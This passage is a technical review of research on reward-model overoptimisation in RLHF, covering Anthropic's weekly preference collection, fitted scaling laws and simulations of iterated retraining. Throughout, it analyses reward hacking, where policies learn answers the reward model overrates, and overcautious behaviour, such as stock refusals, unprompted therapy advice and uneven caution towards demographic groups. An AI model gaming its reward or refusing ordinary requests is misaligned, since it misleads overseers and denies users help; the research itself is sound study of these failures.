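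Scores from the final reward model rose from the base tranche to the best-of-n tranche and again to the online tranche, and the later tranches filled in the top of the range. This evidence is partly circular, since the policies had been trained to score well on earlier versions of the same reward model. But it does confirm that the new comparisons fell in the high-scoring range the team wanted.

The final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70% from the best-of-n tranche and 67% from the online tranche. The team attributed the decline to better answers being harder to tell apart. The Bradley–Terry model partly supports this explanation, because it implies that accuracy can fall without the reward model getting worse. If every pair in a tranche had the same gap in quality, a perfect reward model would be right 74% of the time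 for a gap of 1.05 points and 67% for a gap of 0.71 points.

Other explanations fit equally well. The online tranche was the smallest of the three helpfulness sets, so the reward model had seen the fewest examples of its kind, and the raters' choices may have been noisier. The three figures also don't measure how much the fresh comparisons helped, because they all come from a reward model trained on every tranche. Measuring that would require a reward model trained without online data, scored on the same test that produced the 67% figure.

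### The same number of comparisons from different answers

Raters clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained without it. But the online policies also used about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their first two tranches, and by that formula, doubling the number of helpfulness comparisons adds about one percentage point to the reward model's accuracy, close to Stiennon's figure for summaries. An extra 20% would add about 0.3 points. The improved settings could have mattered more, because the reward model could process conversations twice as long and the training algorithm went over each sample four times instead of once.

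The team then ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness only. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the base tranche and another on the same number drawn from all three tranches, about 15,000 from each. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data at various stages of training.

This is the most informative result in the paper. The number of comparisons was held fixed, as in Christiano's ablation, which rules out the simplest objection to online collection, that the later policies were better only because they had more data. The result also extends Christiano's finding from video games to open-ended conversation.

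However, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from weekly rounds. Two thirds of the mixture came from newer sources, but half of that was best-of-n data, which can be collected with a reward model and without reinforcement learning. A mixture of base and best-of-n comparisons might have done nearly as well. The falling accuracy across tranches made the team optimistic that online training would beat best-of-n collection in the long run, but it didn't compare the two using datasets of equal size.

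Several other things changed along with the source of the answers:

- **Raters.** The pool of raters changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected that its quality had improved. Later comparisons may simply have been better judgements.
- **Conversations.** Partway through, the team sent its select raters a list of more advanced things to try, such as asking for edits in several steps. It also discouraged repetition, which may have pushed experienced raters towards unusual topics.
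- **Training prompts.** Each policy trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, plus others that a language model had written. The two policies therefore practised on different questions as well as training against different reward models.
- **Edited answers.** During online collection, Upwork raters could rewrite one of the model's answers. The team then recorded the rewritten answer as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data, but it put human writing into a tranche that otherwise came from models.

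None of these seems likely to account for the whole preference, but together they make it hard to say how large the effect of fresh answers was.

The two datasets were also the same size, but to get its 15,000 online comparisons, Anthropic first needed policies trained against reward models built on tens of thousands of earlier comparisons. A team limited to 44,000 comparisons in total would have had to start its weekly rounds with much weaker policies. The result shows that comparisons between better answers are more valuable once a team has them, but it doesn't settle how a team starting from nothing should collect a fixed number of comparisons.

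Finally, raters judged which policy was better, not how long exploitation was delayed. One policy can be better than another at every stage of training and still begin to decline after the same number of steps. Bai and colleagues didn't estimate how much further a policy could train safely after each round.

### The gap between predicted and actual preferences

The reward model's scores were still unreliable despite weekly collection. The team had raters compare versions of its final policies from different stages of training and converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. A lead of either 174 Elo points or one point in the reward model's score means that raters should prefer the stronger model's answer 73% of the time. Raters' comparisons showed that the policies improved considerably, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

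An appendix to the paper attributes the gap to three causes. One is that the conversations differed. The reward model's prediction came from conversations in which other models had written the earlier replies and the policy added only the last one. When raters tested the policies, the competing policies wrote every reply. Reinforcement learning had also trained the policies only on single replies, so they hadn't practised writing all the replies in a conversation.

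Score differences may also not add up across policies. If policy A scores two points higher than B, and B scores two points higher than C, raters should prefer A to B, and B to C, about 88% of the time. The formula then implies that A leads C by four points and that raters prefer A to C 98% of the time. Real raters might prefer A to C only 93% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.6 points. The reward model would then overestimate the total improvement even though it had scored each neighbouring pair correctly.

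The remaining cause is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write text that the reward model overrates.

To separate the causes, the team first had the reward model score the conversations that raters had held. This closed a significant part of the gap, so that part came from the difference between conversations. The team then had the reward model pick a winner in each pair that raters had judged and calculated Elo scores from those picks. Using picks instead of scores made no significant difference.

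Even after both steps, the reward model's picks implied more progress than the raters' choices did on the same pairs of answers. This gap is the clearest sign of reward hacking in the final policies, though the paper shows it only in a graph, without giving a number.

Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid when feedback is collected in batches, because the final policy produces answers that no rater has yet compared. Another week of collection would have covered those answers, but training on the new feedback would have produced a policy with the same problem. Later simulations examined whether the gap shrinks from one round to the next, which can't be determined from Anthropic's five weeks of data.

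Anthropic saw a similar discrepancy when it compared its models with professional writers. Raters preferred the final helpful-and-harmless policy's answers to the writers' only 56% of the time, but the reward model typically scored the policy's answers higher. Bai and colleagues suspected that much of the reward model's preference arose because the policies had overfitted to it. Human writing was also unlike nearly everything in the reward model's training data. Both measures depend on the raters, who could not penalise errors too subtle for them to notice.

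### Good refusals were rare in the harmlessness data

Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy and professional help to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team traced this to having asked red-teaming raters to choose the worse answer.

Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer so that raters could explore how badly the model might behave. But this meant that conversations rarely continued from good answers. Suppose one answer in ten was a thoughtful refusal. A rater who always chose the worse of two answers would continue from a refusal only when both were refusals, or 1% of the time, compared with 19% for a rater who always chose the better one.

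The reward model could still learn that refusing is better than explaining how to rob a bank. It needed comparisons between two harmless answers of different quality to learn that a patient explanation is better than "I can't answer that". Such pairs were rare, and a rater looking for the more harmful answer might have had little reason to choose between them. If the choice was close, the rater would probably have marked the weakest preference, and the team would have discarded the comparison.

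The scores during training fit this explanation. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's answers scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, where comparisons were scarce. On ordinary requests for help, its scores stayed within the range the data covered well. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Even with a single reward model, the same length of training can therefore be too long for some prompts and too short for others.

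An outside audit has since put numbers on the shortage. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, took a random tenth of the 42,000 red-teaming conversations that Anthropic had released and classified the answers recorded as less harmful. They sorted about 4,200 by hand:

| Type of answer recorded as the better one | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
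| Harmless because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Good refusals were therefore uncommon. The 11.8% also includes plain refusals, so the answers Anthropic wanted, in which the model engages with a harmful request and tries to talk the user out of it, were even rarer. In nearly half of the winning answers, the model failed to understand or respond. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that a model could learn to reproduce those failures, since the data rewards them.

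The audit also reveals a drawback of leaving definitions to crowd workers. Their freedom produced varied red-teaming prompts, from questions about alphabet soup to violent crime, but all comparisons counted equally, however serious the request. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming data than in the helpfulness data, so a model could learn to associate the words themselves with refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues trained small models on the dataset and found that they could become more overcautious with some demographic groups than with others. The varied prompts still lacked the ordinary, friendly conversations about those groups that would have corrected the association.

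Collecting more harmlessness data in the same way would not have solved the problem. A flat refusal would still have counted as the least harmful answer, so it would have remained easy to learn and hard to improve on. The weekly rounds didn't help either, because they included no red-teaming. Anthropic partly fixed the policies by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, so that they were optimised less on prompts where the reward model was unreliable. It recommended that others have raters choose the better answer, although in its own early attempts raters found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at once, and they made mistakes.

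### Whether the raters wanted the stock replies

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) put more of the blame on the raters, attributing the assistant's evasiveness to crowd workers who rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. A footnote mentions the choose-the-worse design as another possible cause.

The two explanations imply different results from collecting more data. If the data lacked good refusals, raters who saw one beside a stock reply would choose the good refusal, and a few thousand new comparisons would correct the reward model. If raters considered the stock reply at least as harmless as the good refusal, the same comparisons would confirm its high score. That judgment would not have been wrong under the original instructions, which asked only about harm.

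The later paper has some evidence on this. The team trained a new helpful-and-harmless policy on human comparisons from the earlier period, then told raters to prefer the thoughtful answer whenever two answers were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the policy's harmlessness rating fell late in training. The team suspected that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive, which the old comparisons had rewarded but the new instructions penalised.

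Scores from a separate model, which Anthropic had trained to predict harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, support that suspicion. By this measure, the same policy became less harmful as training went on. The policy was apparently getting safer in the narrow sense it had learned from the old data, while raters liked its answers less. But the raters had also changed, from Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers for the earlier comparisons to Surge AI workers for the new tests. The change in instructions is the more natural explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the change in raters.

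*Constitutional AI* also complicates both explanations. In its main method, a language model replaced the human raters for harmlessness. The model used a written principle, such as choosing what a wise and polite person would say, to pick the less harmful of two answers. This produced 182,831 comparisons, about four times as many as the earlier team had collected from people. Bai and colleagues generated the answers with the same model that reinforcement learning would start from, because they expected this to improve coverage, at least early in training.

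The resulting policies were almost never evasive. When trained too long, though, they developed a stock reply of their own, telling most people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". No crowd worker had rewarded this reply for harmlessness, and nobody had asked the judging model to choose the worse answer. Long training against a fixed reward model was apparently enough to produce it, although the wording of the principles also contributed, since rewriting them to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

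The team wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison, rather than using the same one every time. This resembles widening a pool of raters. From reading the output, the team judged the resulting reward model to be noticeably more robust, but it did not measure this. Sixteen instructions to one language model are also a weak substitute for judgements from many different people.

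## Fitted curves for how data volume and repeated rounds delay exploitation

Anthropic didn't measure how much further each weekly round of data collection let a policy train safely. Doing so would require human ratings at many points along many training runs, which would be too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and fitted simple formulas to the results. These formulas also give a first estimate of the effect repeated rounds should have.

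### A reward model in place of the raters

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that the InstructGPT team had trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it as the gold reward model, meaning they treated its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the answer that the gold model scored higher always counted as the preferred one. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models while the gold model scored the same answers. They measured gold scores in standard deviations and set the starting policy's average to zero.

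The team optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which selects among the policy's answers without changing the policy. For best-of-n, the team calculated the KL distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the true distance.

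One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that scored highest on the small model was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a confused description of a tornado. The small model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had fallen to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. Most people would probably disagree with that ranking, but the experiment judges answers only by their gold scores.

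### Two curves and their peaks

On single prompts the gold score jumps around like this. Averaged over many prompts, it rises smoothly and then falls. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance, because scores tend to grow roughly in proportion to it:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1, and β again controls the decline. Both α and β were fitted separately for each method, and their values change with the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

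Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values, not fitted ones, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(4), or about 55. The exponential makes the peak's position very sensitive to β, so raising β to 0.25 moves it down to about 20.

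Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The slope of their reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero. They tried versions without this defect, but these fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

KL distances also aren't comparable across the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar amount of improvement or damage. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance and only acted like stopping training earlier, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

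Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. They link α to random noise in the small model's score, which makes true quality rise more slowly than the score but can't make it fall. For example, if the score is true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. They link β mainly to errors that can make quality fall, such as when a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won keeps rewarding length far beyond anything in its data. This is the coverage problem again, and fresh comparisons should be able to correct it.

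### More comparisons

To test the effect of data volume, the team held the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. But α and β changed less regularly with data volume than with reward-model size, and the team gave no formula relating them to data volume.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. After 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. A loss of 0.686 means the correct answer got a probability of about 50.4% (as a geometric mean), which rose to 52.0% with 8,000 comparisons. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, so the reward models needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Larger models didn't need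 noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues thought it might be peculiar to their set-up.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found similar trends with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For best-of-n, they had to flip a quarter of the labels to make the decline in gold score easy to see, because they could only test up to n = 12,500. They also found that held-out loss is a poor predictor of overoptimisation. Of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the one with the highest loss wasn't overoptimised, while others with lower losses were. Gao's team had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust. That may hold on average across datasets of very different sizes,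 but a developer trains against one particular reward model, which may differ from the average.

### The square-root-log law

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the formula for data volume that Gao's team had lacked. They began with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons carry information about at most 2M of them. At best, a policy can pick the best answer in that set, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number. If only a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt and the policy may move a KL distance of at most K, then

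gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With little optimisation, that term is K, so more data doesn't help. As optimisation increases, the data term becomes the smaller one, and further training can only exploit the reward model's errors. The paper also proves that a suitable choice of pairs can reach this bound up to a constant factor. In practice, K should grow in step with log M. A dataset 500 times as large would therefore support an extra KL distance of only about 6.2, which for best-of-n means drawing about 500 times as many answers.

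In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers from one fixed 4-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached.

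For the smallest reward model, the peak gain across ten dataset sizes was close to linear in √(log M) (R² = 0.992). A line in log M fit almost as well (R² = 0.990), and the difference was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to √M or to M fit much worse (R² = 0.803 and 0.571). The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns from more data diminish steeply, but it doesn't show which of the two logarithmic laws fits this model better.

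Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The gain itself doesn't rise by 40%, because the fitted line also has an intercept. Increasing the gain by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under the square-root-log law, or 150 million under the log law. The choice between the laws makes no practical difference within the range of the experiment, but it greatly changes predictions beyond that range.

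The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits were looser, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.96, and log M now fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest reward model. These errors were random and independent, like those of careless raters, so the result doesn't extend to a bias that most raters share.

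The √(log M) relationship also held for larger reward models. With clean labels, it explained about 99% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97% for the 4-billion-parameter one, and its advantage over log M was statistically significant in both cases. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, made little difference. But the researchers never trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further from its starting point.

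The law doesn't separate the effect of data volume from that of prompt diversity. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, and some of the benefit of larger datasets probably came from diversity. If the gold score was still rising at n = 8,192 for the best reward models, the recorded peaks also understate what the largest datasets could support. Finding the peak required the gold model's scores, which a developer working with real raters doesn't have.

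Evidence from human preferences is less regular. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs built from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The loss fell steadily as a power law on tests with deliberately flawed answers, but soon levelled off or even rose on tests of subjective preference. Test loss isn't the same as quality after optimisation, as Coste's five reward models show, but the result is a reason not to assume that a law fitted to one gold model's scores will hold for human preferences.

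### Why one comparison can produce an extreme score

A large dataset can still contain answers that raters have hardly compared. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses an example with three answers to show how standard reward-model training handles them. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset has a thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2, but only one between answers 1 and 3.

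Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answer 1 should beat either rival 73% of the time, so it will win about 731 of the thousand comparisons with answer 2. The gap that best fits 731 wins and 269 losses is 1.0, the correct value, because that is where the upward push from the wins balances the downward push from the losses.

Answer 3 appears in only one comparison, so no opposite result limits the fitted gap between it and answer 1. If answer 1 wins, the loss from that comparison keeps falling as the gap grows, to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so with enough training the gap grows without limit. If answer 3 wins, which has a 27% chance, the gap falls without limit. The reward model then ranks a worthless answer far above the best one, and a policy trained hard enough will give answer 3 every time.

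As with the praising answers, more comparisons of the old kind would not help, but a few fresh ones probably would. The danger grows with the number of rare answers. If ten worthless answers are each compared with answer 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 96%.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-answer problem in which the reward model's expected loss has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The 9% is roughly the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (37%) multiplied by the chance that the wrong answer wins (27%). A real reward model shares its parameters across all answers and stops training after a finite time, so its scores stay finite, but it can still become far more confident than one judgement justifies.

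The example also explains why developers often train reward models for a single pass. After one small update from equal scores, an answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Even if answer 3 wins its only comparison, answer 1's score is about 461 times as large. Rare answers stay near the middle because few comparisons affect their scores.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to train reward models for longer. After each pass through the data, their method replaces each preference label with a blend of that label and the reward model's predicted probability. With suitable settings, scores for common pairs reach the right values before their labels change much, while labels for rare pairs drift towards 50% before their scores become extreme. They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Policies trained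 against ordinary reward models began to get worse within a few thousand steps, while those trained with the new method kept improving.

Coste and colleagues get a similar result by training five reward models and using the lowest of their scores, or subtracting a penalty where the scores disagree. Both versions practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. These methods make a policy avoid answers for which the reward model has little training data, but finding out whether such an answer is good takes a new comparison. Zhu and colleagues studied random variation in preference data, and they acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overoptimisation.

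### What k rounds should buy

The reinforcement learning curve gives a way to estimate the value of repeated rounds. Suppose a team wants to move a total distance d and divides it into k equal rounds. Before each round it trains a new reward model, as good near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy. Each round then begins again at the steep start of the curve and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

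R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Gao and colleagues give the same formula in a short passage on iterated RLHF. Compared with one long round, k rounds add βd log k to the gold score at the same total distance. The peak moves to d = k × exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far out and k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Rounds | Distance at the peak | Gold score at d = 55 | Gold score at the peak |
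|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 109 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 218 | 26 | 44 |
| 8 | 437 | 34 | 87 |

Only the ratios in this table are meaningful. A gain of 44 standard deviations isn't credible, and a d of 218 corresponds to a KL distance of nearly 48,000, while most of Coste's reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150.

The formula also can't hold for very many short rounds, because log k grows without limit, a result of the formula's infinite slope at zero. An alternative that Gao's team tried, d(α − β log(1 + d)), has a finite slope. With the same α and β, it gives almost the same score for four rounds at d = 55, about 25 instead of 26, but its score at that distance can't exceed αd, or 55, for any number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail below some minimum distance per round and left finding that distance to later work.

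They also assumed that distances add up across rounds, which is plausible if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. But KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared length, so if four rounds each moved the policy a distance of 55 in unrelated directions, the total distance would be about 109 rather than 218. The policy would still gain from all four rounds, but its distance from the starting point would be a poor measure of how much it had been optimised.

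In the formula, new rounds reduce only the losses that come from β. They don't reduce the noise that Gao and colleagues associate with α, because each new reward model is as noisy as the last. The formula also omits errors that the raters share. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

The most important assumption is that each new reward model is as good as the first, with the same α and β. Suppose β rises from 0.2 to 0.25 after the first round, and the team keeps training for 55 units per round. Each later round then gains 55 × (1 − 0.25 × 4) = 0, because the policy's score rises to a peak and then falls back to where the round started. Stopping each round at 20 units would still gain about 5 points, but the team would need to know that β had changed.

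One reason to expect some deterioration is that Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on answers from later policies. A policy that has already improved may also have less left to gain. When Gao's team optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger policy started higher and gained less, though both peaked at about the same distance.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the comparisons. If a team splits a fixed budget across four rounds without pooling, each reward model gets a quarter of the data. Under the square-root-log law, this does little harm when the budget is large. Cutting 300,000 comparisons to 75,000 lowers √(log M) from 3.55 to 3.35, which keeps about four fifths of the improvement over 600 comparisons. With a budget of 8,000 comparisons, though, each round would get 2,000, and Gao's reward models hardly beat chance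 at that size. Pooling the data would help the later rounds, but not the first.

This calculation applies a law outside the conditions under which Aouad and colleagues established it. Their comparisons all came from one fixed model, and their theory requires the choice of pairs to be independent of the rewards. Repeated rounds deliberately break that condition, because each policy writes its answers after learning from earlier judgements. The theory also treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, so finding one good answer does not help to find others. A real policy can use good answers to find more, which may be why Anthropic's mixture of newer answers beat an equal number of comparisons from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds and found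 that the gains began to level off after three.

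## Four simulated rounds of retraining under long optimisation

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, uses a simulation to test whether repeated rounds of retraining end overoptimisation, postpone it or let it return in a new form each time. It also varies the choices a team makes in every round: which comparisons to train the reward model on, whether to use the earlier reward models as well, and how to initialise the next policy.

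### One round of the simulation

The team reused the set-up that Coste and colleagues had built for a single round. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. The team first trained it to imitate example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for testing RLHF methods. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The team trained a new reward model on these choices, starting each time from the same pretrained network. This reward model had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. The team then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, scoring the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

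Four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results. That was fast enough to repeat most configurations with eight random seeds.

Several settings made exploitation likely, so the first round is a harsh baseline. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so even a KL distance of 200 reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The first reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Gao's reward models hardly beat chance even with 2,000. The team also trained the model on those comparisons five times, and Zhu and colleagues had shown that long training on the same data can produce an extreme score from a single chance verdict.

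In that round, the policy's gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 and became negative. The zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so the fall matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at large distances, whichever comparisons the team had kept. Successive rounds raised the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance, but the gains were small after the third round.

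### Old comparisons, new comparisons or both

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. In this test, every policy restarted from the original model, and only the newest reward model supplied the scores.

| Reward model | Comparisons it learned from | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000, between the original model's answers | Collapses beyond a KL distance of about 200 |
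| Round 4, latest only | 1,000, between the round-3 policy's answers | No collapse |
| Round 4, equal sample | 1,000, drawn equally from all four rounds | No collapse, slightly better than latest only |
| Round 4, pooled | All 4,000 | Best, most clearly at KL distances of 50 to 200 |

Pooled data has two advantages, newer answers and four times as much data, which the other conditions help to separate. The round-1 and latest-only reward models each learned from 1,000 comparisons, and the policies trained against them started from the same model and ran for the same number of steps. The two conditions differed in which policy had written the compared answers, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. The equal sample and the pooled data came from the same rounds. Neither led to a collapse, but the larger pooled set gave better scores.

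Fresh answers therefore seem to have prevented the worst failure, while more data improved results further at moderate distances. It is less certain that the equal sample outperformed the latest batch, because the latest-only condition had four seeds instead of eight.

The experiment didn't test a single round with 4,000 comparisons between the original model's answers, which would matter to any team with a fixed budget. By the fourth round, all three strategies had collected 4,000 labels, though the latest-only strategy had discarded 3,000 of them. The square-root-log law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that a bigger first batch would have helped only a little, since going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises √(log M) from 2.63 to 2.88. But they fitted that law to best-of-n sampling with different models, so it can't replace the missing run.

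Old comparisons probably helped because every new policy restarted from the original model. As each policy trained towards a KL distance of 200, its answers first resembled the original model's, then those of a lightly trained policy. The latest batch contained few answers of either kind because it came from a policy at the end of its training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updated a policy and its reward model over two rounds, also found that mixing older and newer preference data gave a better policy than using either alone.

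Pooling requires no extra labels, since the team collects 1,000 new ones per round anyway, but it makes reward-model training longer each time. The equal sample was meant to avoid the longer training, but it didn't work as well as the pooled data.

### Giving every instruction equal representation

The paper comes closest to testing prompt diversity with a variation on the equal sample. In the team's algorithm, the policies of all four rounds answer the same instructions, so pooling the rounds adds new answers but no new instructions. An equal sample can also include one instruction several times and omit another as a result.

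By the fourth round, each dataset contributes about 250 of its 1,000 comparisons. If the draws are independent, an instruction has a 0.75⁴ chance, or about 32%, of being left out of all four, so a random sample covers about 684 different instructions. Wolf and colleagues compared this with a sample of the same size that included each of the 1,000 instructions exactly once.

The fuller coverage gave slightly higher gold scores at KL distances between 100 and 250 and otherwise made little difference. The test was narrow, because all the instructions came from AlpacaFarm and a random 684 of them probably represent the collection well. The result suggests that a team needn't worry much about accidental repeats. The test didn't cover training data that lacks a whole type of request, such as the ordinary conversations about religious groups that were missing from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

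### Keeping the old reward models

A team can also keep its earlier reward models and combine them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to combine all the reward models so far: averaging their scores, using the lowest score, and averaging their weights into a single model. Averaging weights takes less compute during policy training, because only one network has to score each answer.

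At 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models' scores or weights did not significantly improve on using the newest reward model alone. Averaging scores had also helped only to a limited extent in Coste's single-round experiments, but taking the lowest score had worked very well. One difference is that Coste's five reward models had all learned from the same comparisons, while those in Wolf's ensembles had learned from different policies' answers.

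The oldest member was trained only on the original model's output, so it is likely to be wrong about the answers that matter in a late round. If it overrates a mannerism by 2 points and three newer models score the mannerism correctly, the average is still half a point too high. Using the lowest score would remove that error, but any single model could then block a good answer by underrating it.

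Reward models with 160 million parameters did better throughout, and the average and lowest-score methods improved most. By the fourth round, both approached the results of pooled data. Larger reward models may generalise better to answers from other rounds, so the older members would do less harm, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Why a continued policy stayed bad

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic restarted its policy from the original model in every round. This discards the previous round's policy training, so continuing from the latest policy looks more efficient. Wolf and colleagues tested both options and a compromise called linear interpolation towards initialisation, which starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights.

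Restarting the policy was the most reliable approach. The continued policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Both policies used reward models trained on equal samples, so the method of choosing data can't explain the difference. The compromise between restarting and continuing improved from round to round on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

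The paper attributes the failure to falling entropy: long training had left the policy with little variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning makes some of a policy's own answers more probable than others. If nearly all of them share the same fault, the new reward model can give them low scores without giving the policy anything better to move towards.

A formula in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows how strong this effect can be. When a team changes the reward model partway through training, the share of answers with a certain trait begins to change in proportion to a covariance. This is the covariance, across answers to the same prompt, between having the trait and the change in score. If the new reward model takes c points off every answer with the trait, and a share p of the answers has it, then

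change in share ∝ −c × p × (1 − p)

When half of the answers have the trait (p = 0.5), the product p(1 − p) is 0.25. When 99.9% have it, the product is about 0.001, so the policy starts to drop the trait 250 times more slowly. Wolf's team drew 256 answers at a time during training, so at p = 0.999 the chance that a batch contains even one answer without the trait is about 23%.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a similar cycle in training with right-or-wrong rewards. When nearly all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the updates become negligible, and the policy stagnates or deteriorates further.

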